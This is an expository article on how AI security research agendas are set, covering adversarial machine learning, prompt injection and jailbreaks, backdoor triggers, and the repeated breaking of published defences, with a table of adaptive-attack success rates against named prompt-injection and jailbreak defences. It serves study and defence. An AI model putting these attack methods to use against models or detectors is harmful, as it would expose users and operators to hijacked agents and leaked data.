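# Setting a research agenda for the security of AI systems: how open problems are found, ranked and funded

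## What a research agenda for AI security is

A research agenda for AI security is a published statement of which unsolved problems in protecting AI systems deserve work, and often in what order. AI security, in its core sense, means protecting an AI system, its data, its trained parameters and the computers around it against deliberate attack. Government agencies, scientific academies, companies and groups of researchers write such agendas. Researchers use them to choose projects, and funders to decide what to pay for. For instance, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out eighteen areas of work, from hardware that shields a running model to rules for what an AI system may do on its own, ranked with the help of experts from industry, government and civil society. Most of its authors work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, or at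 the research institute RAND.

An agenda consists of open problems, which are questions that have no accepted solution but are clear enough for people to recognise progress on them. "Make AI secure" is too vague to count, but how to train an image classifier that withstands doctored pictures without getting worse at ordinary ones is an open problem, because anyone can measure the classifier's accuracy on both kinds of picture.

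### How attackers exploit a machine-learning model

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning model's behaviour depends instead on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and attackers exploit the differences between it and what the designers wanted. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is the source of the examples below.

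In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, though a person would still recognise the signs. An attacker who knows the model's internals can treat this as an optimisation problem. To make the model f give an image x the wrong label t, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, and finds it by computing how changes to each pixel affect the model's output for t. An attacker who can only send images and read the outputs has less information to guide the search, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

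Criminals often attack AI systems without using mathematics. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had disguised by cropping, masking or blurring images. This matters for a research agenda because the attacks most common in the research literature may not be the ones that people use.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Gmail's spam filter kept learning from new mail, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt it so that later malicious messages would get through. A subtler version plants a hidden trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

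A thief can steal a model by copying the weights file from a developer's servers, or by sending a large number of queries to an online service and using the answers to build a model that behaves much like the original. Tramèr and colleagues first used the query method on several commercial services. More recently, Carlini and colleagues used queries to recover one layer of the weights of large language models in commercial use. A thief who has a good copy can compute evasion attacks on it and try them on the original.

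Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text. Suppose a user asks an AI email assistant to summarise the inbox, and one message tells the assistant to forward certain emails to a stranger. The assistant may do so, even though the user did nothing wrong and the attacker never had access to the assistant. The damage grows with what the system can do. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools with limited human supervision, might run the attacker's code or send out private files. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of outsider's attack *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, which the user types in.

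Defences exist against all of these, but the evidence that they work is weak. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it has appeared to work so far.

### The question of AI assurance

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system has the properties claimed for it. It overlaps with adversarial machine learning, the study of how to break and defend such systems, but people who work on assurance want to know what would show that a particular system is secure.

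One successful attack refutes a developer's claim that an email assistant resists prompt injection, but even a hundred failed attacks do not establish it, because the next attacker may be better. Vassilev and colleagues warn that present evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find, and that a result holds only for the moment of the test. Assurance researchers therefore have to work out how much evidence a failed attack provides, who should attempt the attacks and with what budget, and how long the result remains valid.

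AI companies can hire red teams, groups of specialists who attack a client's systems with permission. Gekker and colleagues note that no commercial red team can fully imitate a well-funded state, so a company that passes such a test learns little about whether it could withstand an attack by a state. They therefore propose work on specifications that set out how many person-years of expertise an exercise needs, which tactics the company must allow, and how soon it must fix what the team finds. A list of problems written only by attack researchers could easily omit this work, because it produces no new attack or defence.

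Some work both defends a system and provides evidence about its security. In randomised smoothing, the defender runs a classifier on noisy copies of an input and takes the most likely answer. For some inputs, the defender can then prove that no change below a certain size will flip that answer. The method reduces accuracy somewhat and covers only certain kinds of change.

### Agendas and neighbouring documents

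Several other kinds of document resemble research agendas, and people who write agendas draw on all of them.

A taxonomy sorts and names attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and give each class a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. They do not rank the classes, so an attack that has only worked in a laboratory is listed alongside one that fraudsters use. They do identify some open problems, including the lack of models that stay robust when a supplier has tampered with a component, which they call critical. Someone writing a research agenda can use these entries, but still has to decide which come first.

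A risk review covers what could go wrong and how good the evidence is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and involving experts from more than 30 countries, is an example. The news digest Last Week in AI describes it as a review of scientific research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Risks do not correspond one to one with research problems. A grave risk may call for a law or a bigger security budget instead of research, while an obscure technical problem may be holding up several defences.

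Standards specify how builders should use existing methods, and a research agenda can start from what they leave out. FIPS 140-3, for example, is the US government's standard for modules that perform cryptography and hold secret keys. According to Gekker and colleagues, such standards offer a foundation for protecting hardware against tampering, but their designers did not explicitly plan for attacks by states. They propose research on modules that would hold a model's weights, detect intrusion, erase their secrets and resist attackers who measure power use or electromagnetic emissions. Leading firms estimate that development would take 18 months to four years.

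Finally, a funding call invites researchers to apply for money to work on stated topics. Agencies often publish a request for information first, to learn what researchers could offer before they commit money. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, did so in 2026 for an initiative called AI Forge. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* gives June 22 as the deadline for university researchers to respond, and lists robustness against attack among the topics. A call or request shows which topics an agency might fund, but it need not explain why they take priority over others, which a good agenda should do.

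Some of the eighteen areas in the Irregular and RAND agenda are hardly research problems. Background checks for staff at AI companies mostly depend on someone deciding to do them, and a national strategy to deter the theft of AI models needs officials at least as much as it needs researchers.

### The dispute over scope

People who write these documents disagree about what AI security includes. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners use the term inconsistently. Its own definition adds accountability to the usual aims of keeping systems confidential, intact and available. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives a narrower, formal definition that covers only attacks on AI systems, describing security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

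Gekker and colleagues use a much broader definition, which covers AI systems as targets, as tools for attackers or defenders, and as attackers themselves. It includes protecting model weights, assessing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, using AI to defend ordinary computer systems, and containing AI agents that may be malicious.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, were still working on *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* in August 2026. The project's statement of task emphasises securing AI systems rather than using AI for attack or defence. NSF asked for the project's expert meeting in April 2026 and gave the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 for the work through an *EAGER* award. The Academies covered the use of AI for attack and defence in a separate rapid study, released in June. Its main message, according to Galvin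 (2026) in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, was that society as a whole needs a higher baseline of cybersecurity. NIST has drafted a cybersecurity profile for AI that, according to Last Week in AI, combines securing AI systems, defending with AI, and thwarting attacks made with AI.

An agenda's scope determines which problems experts can rank. If the Academies' emphasis were applied to the Irregular and RAND list, research on AI that writes more secure code would probably drop out, however highly the experts rated it. So would the study of how AI changes cyberattacks on the rest of society. Agents are harder to classify. *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026) reported that the Academies' meeting did discuss how to secure them. But securing an agent against outsiders is a different problem from securing a data centre against the agent running in it, and only the wider definition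 clearly includes the latter.

A wide scope has drawbacks. None of the eighteen areas in the Irregular and RAND agenda has evasion, poisoning or prompt injection in its title, although these attacks take up most of NIST's taxonomy. One reason is that Gekker and colleagues regard the early work on adversarial inputs as foundational, but tied to a time when models did small, bounded tasks. Another is probably that incident reporting and national deterrence now compete with the robustness of classifiers for places in a top ten. A wide scope also makes it harder to find experts who can compare the topics, since few people know both diplomacy and neural networks.

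There is still a fair argument for the wide view. An agent that obeys an injected instruction is both the target of an attack and the means of carrying it out, and a company that runs agents has to deal with both. The narrow view makes it feasible for experts to compare problems. Readers comparing two agendas need to know the scope of each, since a problem missing from one may have been outside its scope rather than judged unimportant by experts.

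### From a problem to funded work

Research agendas are part of a longer process with roughly six steps. Someone *finds* a problem, often by breaking something. Someone *states* it precisely enough for others to work on. A group *combines* it with other problems, merging those that overlap, and *ranks* them. A funder *funds* some of the work, and the agenda's authors or their successors *revise* it as attacks and systems change.

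Organisations describe parts of this sequence in their own terms. The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computing researchers plan long-range work, aims to move from debate to consensus, then to defined initiatives, and then to work with funders, according to the blog that carries *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026). The Paris Peace Forum (2026), an international conference, wants to turn a consultation on AI and cyber risk into a joint roadmap for public and philanthropic funding, with first results in November 2026. These statements of intent show how organisers expect an agenda to reach funders, but such a plan can stall at any step.

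Prompt injection has moved most of the way from discovery to a place on a ranked research agenda. Researchers found it by hijacking applications built on language models. Vassilev and colleagues stated the problem in general terms and pointed to AgentDojo, a test that made progress measurable by recording how often text returned by an agent's tools diverts the agent to an attacker's task. When Gekker and colleagues combined their experts' proposals, prompt injection did not remain a separate item. The nearest item, which the experts ranked third in importance, is a framework for agents' permissions, which would limit the harm a hijacked agent can do rather than prevent the injection.

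Funding is harder to trace. The robustness topic in AI Forge is broad enough to include prompt injection, but a request for information does not commit anyone to fund anything. Revisions are easier to trace. NIST first issued its taxonomy in January 2024 and restructured the section on generative AI in the March 2025 edition to keep up with the technology and with how businesses use it. Gekker and colleagues call their list a first draft.

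## How broken defences set the agenda in adversarial machine learning

Researchers in adversarial machine learning find many of their problems by breaking one another's defences, without needing a committee to choose the problems. One group publishes a defence with promising test results. A second group studies how the defence works and uses that knowledge to design an attack against it, called an adaptive attack. If the attack succeeds, the second group works out why the defence failed, and the reason becomes the next problem to solve. Vassilev and colleagues describe this pattern in NIST's taxonomy, where they note that new defences often appear very powerful but soon fail against attacks their designers did not foresee.

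The cycle works only if attackers and defenders agree on what counts as a successful attack. For image classifiers, most have used the same formal problem.

### The standard problem

As before, the attacker adds a change δ (delta) to an image x in order to fool a classifier f. The size of the change, written ‖δ‖, may be no more than a limit ε (epsilon). The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is when the correct label is y. The worst-case loss for that image is

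max L(f(x + δ), y),

where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The defender looks for a classifier that makes the average of this quantity over many images as small as possible. The "max" represents the attacker, who gets to choose the most damaging permitted change separately for each image. Defenders usually report a simpler figure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes.

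Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in several ways. One is the largest change to any single pixel. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to 8 steps. Another is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which allows a big change to a few pixels if the rest hardly change.

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the field chose this problem. Swapping a picture of a cat for one of a dog changes the classifier's answer but is not an interesting attack, so researchers needed a rule that kept the picture looking the same. A small ε was a convenient stand-in. It also made results measurable, and two laboratories that use the same images, measure of size and ε can compare their robust accuracies. A computer can also find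 a damaging change without human ingenuity by following the slope of the loss.

The worst-case loss is hard to compute because testers cannot try every permitted change. Instead, they run an attack and record the loss it causes, which can never exceed the true worst case and may fall far short of it. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is. Proofs err in the other direction, because a method such as randomised smoothing can prove robustness for only some of the robust images. The true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy a defender can prove and the accuracy measured under the best attack so far.

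### A worked example

A made-up classifier shows how much the results of a weak test and a strong one can differ. Suppose it takes one input, the average brightness of a photograph on a scale from 0 to 100, and labels the photograph "day" above 45 and "night" below. The attacker may change the brightness by at most ε = 8. The classifier correctly labels all ten photographs in the test set, which have brightness 20, 38, 39, 41, 43, 47, 48, 50, 52 and 80.

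The standard attack takes the classifier's score, which is the brightness minus 45, and moves the brightness 8 steps in whichever direction pushes the score towards the wrong answer. This changes the classification of every photograph with a brightness between 37 and 53, which is eight out of ten, so robust accuracy is 20%.

Now a defender adds a step that rounds the brightness to the nearest ten before the classifier reads it. The score then changes in steps, and its slope is zero at each of the ten photographs, so the standard attack has no direction to move in and leaves them unchanged. The defender reports a robust accuracy of 100%.

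But the defended classifier gives the same labels as the old one, because anything below 45 rounds to 40 or less and anything above 45 rounds to 50 or more. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the direction, or try both directions. The same eight photographs then flip and robust accuracy returns to 20%, because the rounding changed the tester's estimate of the worst-case loss but not the loss itself.

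### The agenda before deep learning, 2006 to 2012

The field's first agendas came before the standard problem and were mostly about spam filters and intrusion detectors. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the finished system, how specific the target is, and whether the aim is to slip something past the system or make it unusable. It also suggested several defences, which it described as speculative. It ended with five research directions, mostly posed as questions: how much it matters to keep information from the attacker, whether systems that keep learning can avoid an arms race, and whether anyone can measure the effect of an attack, prove a limit on what a system leaks, or detect an attacker by the attack's side effects. Barreno and colleagues chose these directions as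 the most promising they could see and did not rank them.

Barreno and colleagues also worked out one small case in full, which shows what they meant by a proof. Their detector treats network traffic as points in space, draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of the normal points, and flags anything outside. It retrains regularly on whatever it has accepted as normal. An attacker can feed it points just inside the edge, so that the sphere drifts until it covers an intrusion the detector used to catch. If the detector starts with N honest points, moving the sphere by D times its radius takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. With 1,000 honest points, the attacker needs about 1,700 points to shift the sphere by one radius, 6,400 for two and 19,000 for three. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance, and the bound holds even if the attacker knows everything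 about the detector. To make the calculation possible, Barreno and colleagues deliberately chose a detector too naive to defend a real network.

In their paper, they anticipated much of what followed. They wrote that measuring an algorithm's performance under a particular type of attack would be a simple way to describe its security, but that this would lead to an arms race, because adversaries would devise attacks that the evaluation did not represent well.

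In 2010 a position paper by Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues listed open problems about one narrow task, in which an attacker tries to find a low-effort way past a classifier using as few queries as possible. A solution to that task would be much easier to recognise than an answer to "can machine learning be secure?"

Two years later the field held a week-long meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, the report on the meeting, lists 29 participants, mostly academics, with a few from companies such as Google and Microsoft. One working group discussed how security practitioners already used machine learning, another how to make learning itself secure, and a third where else secure learning might be useful. Participants repeatedly raised security practitioners' reluctance to trust these methods at all. They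 also wanted a proper definition of security for learning systems, and benchmarks to test it.

*Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), the manifesto from the meeting, drew its priority areas from twenty-two invited talks, the group sessions and informal discussion. It particularly emphasised new formal methods with provable guarantees, which few researchers had worked on by then. Barreno and colleagues (2006) had also asked for proofs, but the two calls are not quite independent, since three of the manifesto's five authors had co-written the earlier paper.

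The Dagstuhl manifesto mentioned computer vision, chiefly in biometrics, among applications outside the traditional scope of computer security. At about the same time, researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool deep neural networks, and image classifiers soon became the field's main test case. This discovery influenced the next ten years of research more than the manifesto did, but it also gave researchers what the Dagstuhl participants had asked for, a defined objective and a way to benchmark it.

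### How the defences fell, 2017 to 2020

Researchers proposed defences soon after the problem was identified. Some hoped to detect doctored images rather than classify them correctly, which sounds easier. Carlini and Wagner then bypassed ten such detectors. Tramèr later showed that detecting these images is as hard as classifying them robustly, and Vassilev and colleagues conclude that detection offers no easy way around the original problem. Here the full cycle ran from an idea, through a series of failures, to a general result.

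Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the flaw from the brightness example in published defences. A defence obfuscates the gradient, or slope, when it makes the slope useless to an attacker without removing the input changes that fool the model. Some defences did this with a step like rounding. Others added randomness, so that the slope varied between runs, or used such long chains of calculation that it shrank to nothing or became extremely large. They examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

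They also described signs that a defence has this flaw. One is that random guessing finds damaging changes that the slope-following attack misses, as it would in the brightness example. Other researchers began to use five of these signs as a test, and considered a defence sound if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the test cannot be conclusive because the signs do not cover every case of the flaw. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, which often appear robust because of this flaw.

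By 2020 most people accepted that a defence needs testing with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke all thirteen, although the defenders had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. The earlier tests had been incomplete, and no single strategy would have beaten every defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to its target. Defenders were no longer measuring the wrong thing, as they had been in 2018, but many lacked the skill to test their defences properly or did not try hard enough to break their own work.

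Athalye and colleagues took a whole class of defences from one conference, so their seven out of nine gives some indication of how common the flaw was that year. Because Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate a range of strategies, their thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of the share of all defences that would fail, though it does show that competent authors at good conferences get this wrong.

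Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as methods that did hold up. Adversarial training tries to reduce the worst-case loss directly. The computer searches for a damaging change to each training image, then adjusts the weights so that the classifier still gives the right label. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that training on a fixed set of weak, precomputed changes fails quickly, and that the method gives meaningful robustness only when the search is run afresh within the training loop. Even then, it protects only against the kind of change used in training. It also takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, does not yet scale to large models.

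### The missing attacker

While some researchers were breaking defences against small perturbations, others asked who would attack that way. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can take the sign down. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that most papers on defences had studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. They said that anyone who studies the rules of such a game in the name of security should give at least one good example of a real system and a motivated attacker to whom those rules apply. They regarded an honest attempt at this, even in rough outline, as the bare minimum. The attack did not have to have happened already, and they wanted researchers to think about future threats too.

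Most of what is known about real attackers suggests that they have no reason to keep their changes to an input below a fixed limit, ε. The criminals who disguised phishing pages by cropping and blurring did not try to keep the changes small. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a service that checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

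The usual reply is that researchers have to start with the simple case. A classifier that fails against an attacker limited to tiny changes will also fail against one allowed to make large changes, because the second attacker can still make the tiny ones. Robustness to tiny changes is therefore necessary for security, though not sufficient. Rando and colleagues defend work on small perturbations on these grounds, and add that if the field cannot make progress on carefully scoped problems, it has little hope of making progress on vaguer ones.

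This is a good argument when the attacker controls the exact pixels, as with an image uploaded to a website. It is weaker for a camera looking at a face or a road sign, because the attacker cannot set individual pixels and may not be able to make the tiny changes at all. The argument also doesn't show that a solution would help much with wigs, only that one would be needed.

Another reply is that the research is worth doing even without an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists protection against a real adversary as only one of the reasons to study these defences. Machines that beat humans on ordinary images can drop to random guessing on images that an adversary has altered slightly, which suggests that they make decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans. If so, robustness measures progress in machine learning whether or not anyone attacks. This seems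 a respectable reason to do the research, but it is not a reason for a security funder to pay for it, and Gilmer and colleagues directed their demand at work that claims to be about security. Rando and colleagues come close to settling the matter by proposing that every paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly.

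### Language models

In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They discuss six areas, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developer tried to block, and prompt injection.

Success is harder to define for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers. An image attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong label, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the model gives a "harmful" answer, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. There is also no natural ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change the input, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed. Researchers therefore allow any input, and some even allow the attacker to retrain the model. No agreed rule excludes asking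 a model to repeat a harmful sentence, though that is plainly not a discovery. Machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model, has also become harder to define. It used to mean producing a model indistinguishable from one never trained on a given example, and exact solutions existed. Now developers want to remove whole topics, such as knowledge of bioweapons, while keeping the model's other knowledge of biology.

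Solutions are harder to find because text does not vary smoothly. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, but cannot do the same with a word. Automatic search over text is inefficient, and people who write jailbreaks by hand still beat it. This also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs a fast supply of strong attacks. Evaluation is harder too. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. If the defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can get a near-perfect score while missing whatever the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat the test.

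Prompt injection is slightly easier to evaluate, because the attacker's aim is often concrete and tests like AgentDojo can measure success directly. But realistic test environments take a lot of work to build, and Rando and colleagues see no obvious way to simplify the problem as the small ε did for images.

The paper also addresses opposing views. One is that problems look harder because the field is finally working on real ones after years of toy ones. The paper replies that an attack on a vague problem can be valuable where the harm is clear, but that scientific understanding needs well-defined subproblems. Another view is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. The paper concedes that this may be true for the average attack but maintains that worst-case security has barely improved. The subtitle therefore somewhat overstates the paper's argument. This is a position paper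 that illustrates its case with examples from the literature and does not count anything.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests of twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had published attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with whichever adaptive method looked most promising. The methods included reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes variations. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

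| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%; fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction against harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
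| StruQ | Trains the model on injected instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injected instructions | 96%; 2% for fixed attacks |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, much as with no defence |
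| MELON | Runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and compares its actions | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used each defence's own style of test. They also gave the attacker as much computing power as it needed, so the results show that someone can break these defences but not how many resources that would take. This matters to a company whose attackers are mostly opportunists. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks.

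Nasr and colleagues blame the original results on the way people test defences. Many defenders reuse a fixed collection of old attack texts. Others run a slow, general-purpose search that isn't tailored to the defence. One popular method sends the model 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They write that evaluation is worse than it was for image classifiers ten years earlier. Well-known papers had set out the lessons of 2018 and 2020, but a neighbouring group of researchers started again without them.

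On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans a little, since it sets one algorithm against the best of several hundred people. Still, algorithms beat humans at attacking image classifiers. Until automated attacks on text improve, a convincing test of a defence needs skilled people, who are expensive. Developing better automated attacks is therefore an open problem for defenders.

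All twelve defences are meant to stop the model from following the attacker's instructions or to detect the attack in progress. None limits what an agent can do once an attack succeeds, so these results are a fair reason to take seriously the high rank that the Irregular and RAND experts gave to a framework for agents' permissions.

Nicholas Carlini is an author of the attacks on the ten detectors, of the papers of 2018 and 2020, and of both of these. The overlap does not make the findings doubtful, because anyone can check that a defence is broken, but it suggests that the cycle depends on a small number of people who are good at breaking defences and willing to spend their time on it. They can only break defences that somebody has published, so a problem for which nobody has proposed a defence does not enter the cycle, however serious it is.

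### The open challenges in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues repeat much of this record in a government document, including the failures of the ten detectors, the gradient-masking defences and the thirteen defences of 2020. In discussing evaluation, they argue, as the attackers had, that researchers should try to break the defences they propose and that the field needs standard benchmarks. Papers rest on different assumptions and methods, which routinely makes their results impossible to compare.

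A single robustness score doesn't show how much accuracy a defence gives up on ordinary inputs. Suppose one defence gives 90% accuracy on ordinary images and 50% on attacked ones, and another gives 85% and 60%. Which is better depends on whether accuracy on ordinary images or robustness matters more. A third defence with 84% and 49% is worse than both. The first two lie on what economists call the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to plot new defences this way, with fairness and other properties alongside accuracy and robustness. How these properties trade off against each other is an open problem, and the extra measurements mean more work for every evaluation.

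Several of their other challenges come from changes in how people build models:

- No single organisation controls all the data behind a large model. Many datasets are lists of links to other people's servers, which puts part of the training material outside the developer's protection.
- Models that handle both images and text might be expected to cross-check one against the other. In practice an attack on only one of them can be enough.
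- Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and harmfully after compression.
- Theorists have described hidden triggers that no test could detect. If anyone makes them practical, inspecting a finished model will not be enough, and developers will have to guard against insiders at every stage of its production. US agencies already run a programme, TrojAI, on detecting triggers of the ordinary kind.

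Some of these entries come from broken defences. Others extend known attacks to new kinds of system, and the undetectable trigger is a mathematical construction. The list is not in order of priority.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that challenges the value of testing language models: as long as a model has any probability of some undesired behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack. They still think testing is worthwhile, since it can close off many routes and make attacks require more effort than most attackers will make. But they advise organisations that hand important decisions to a model to consider measures beyond testing. They deliberately do not address how an organisation should decide, from such evidence, whether to use the model at all.

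## How AI assurance derives its open problems from missing evidence

People who work on AI assurance find open problems by starting with a claim that an organisation needs reason to believe before it relies on an AI system. They split the claim into smaller ones and ask what evidence would support each. Where nobody can produce adequate evidence, they record a research problem. They don't need to start from a broken defence, so they can find problems that nobody has tried to solve yet.

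### The assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence might be test results, a mathematical proof, a review of the code or records of past use. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim believable.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

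OpenAI published similar definitions in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants a safety claim to be specific enough for evidence to test, and to state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. The safety case as a whole must also state any remaining risk. "The assistant is secure" would fail this standard, while "Version 4 of the assistant, without web access, does not reveal one customer's orders to another" comes much closer to meeting it.

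### An agent with confidential records

Suppose a clinic wants an AI agent to answer messages from patients. The agent can read medical records, draft letters and send replies. The clinic must be able to rely on the claim that the agent never gives a patient's record to someone who isn't entitled to see it. No single test could establish that, so an assurance team splits it up:

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | What is missing |
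|---|---|---|
| In ordinary use, the agent discloses a record by mistake in fewer than one in a million requests | Millions of realistic trials, each one checked | Realistic test records that belong to no real patient; a reliable automatic check for disclosures, including paraphrased ones |
| A hostile message cannot make the agent disclose a record | Failed attacks by skilled people, or a proof | A rule for turning failed attacks into a limit on the risk |
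| Other software stops any letter that contains the wrong patient's record | Code review and ordinary security testing | Little for whole records; a lot if the agent blends several records into one letter |
| The agent in the clinic behaves like the one in the tests | Version records and repeated tests | A way to tell which updates leave old results valid |

The team also needs to argue that these sub-claims, if all true, are enough to establish the main claim, a step that is easy to forget.

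Some gaps in the table can be filled without research. The clinic's engineers already know how to keep version records and review code, and only need the time to do it. Part of assurance is working out which missing evidence can be collected with existing methods and which requires new ones.

### Three million trials

The claim about mistakes is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose the agent wrongly discloses a record in a fraction p of ordinary requests. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no disclosure in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean result:

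(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent discloses a record in fewer than 1% of requests. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one trial produces a disclosure, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

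At a rate of one disclosure per million requests, a group of clinics that handles 2,000 requests a day would still expect a disclosure about every 500 days, so the target isn't unreasonably strict.

Running the trials is feasible, since a thousand copies of the agent, each taking a minute per trial, would finish in 50 hours. But nobody can read three million letters, so the tester needs a program to spot disclosures, which will miss some. If it catches only half of them, a clean result supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, and the tester needs six million trials for the same bound. The program's miss rate is also hard to measure when there are hardly any disclosures to find.

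The trials must resemble the clinic's real requests and be independent of one another. Three million variations on a thousand invented messages may provide little more evidence than a thousand trials.

### When an attacker picks the input

The 3/n bound limits the average failure rate over requests drawn at random from ordinary use, but security depends on the worst input an attacker can find. Suppose an odd sequence of words makes the agent disclose whatever record it has open, and one ordinary request in a billion contains that sequence. A test of three million random requests would have a 99.7% chance of missing it, and the tester could then correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. But an attacker who has found the sequence succeeds on the first try and can use it again.

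Adding known attacks to the test set doesn't solve this, because the bound would not cover an adaptive attack that someone designs to target this particular agent.

Repetition also helps the attacker. If a hostile message works once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sends it 1,000 times will probably see nothing. An attacker who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the calculation behind the tester's 3/n bound.

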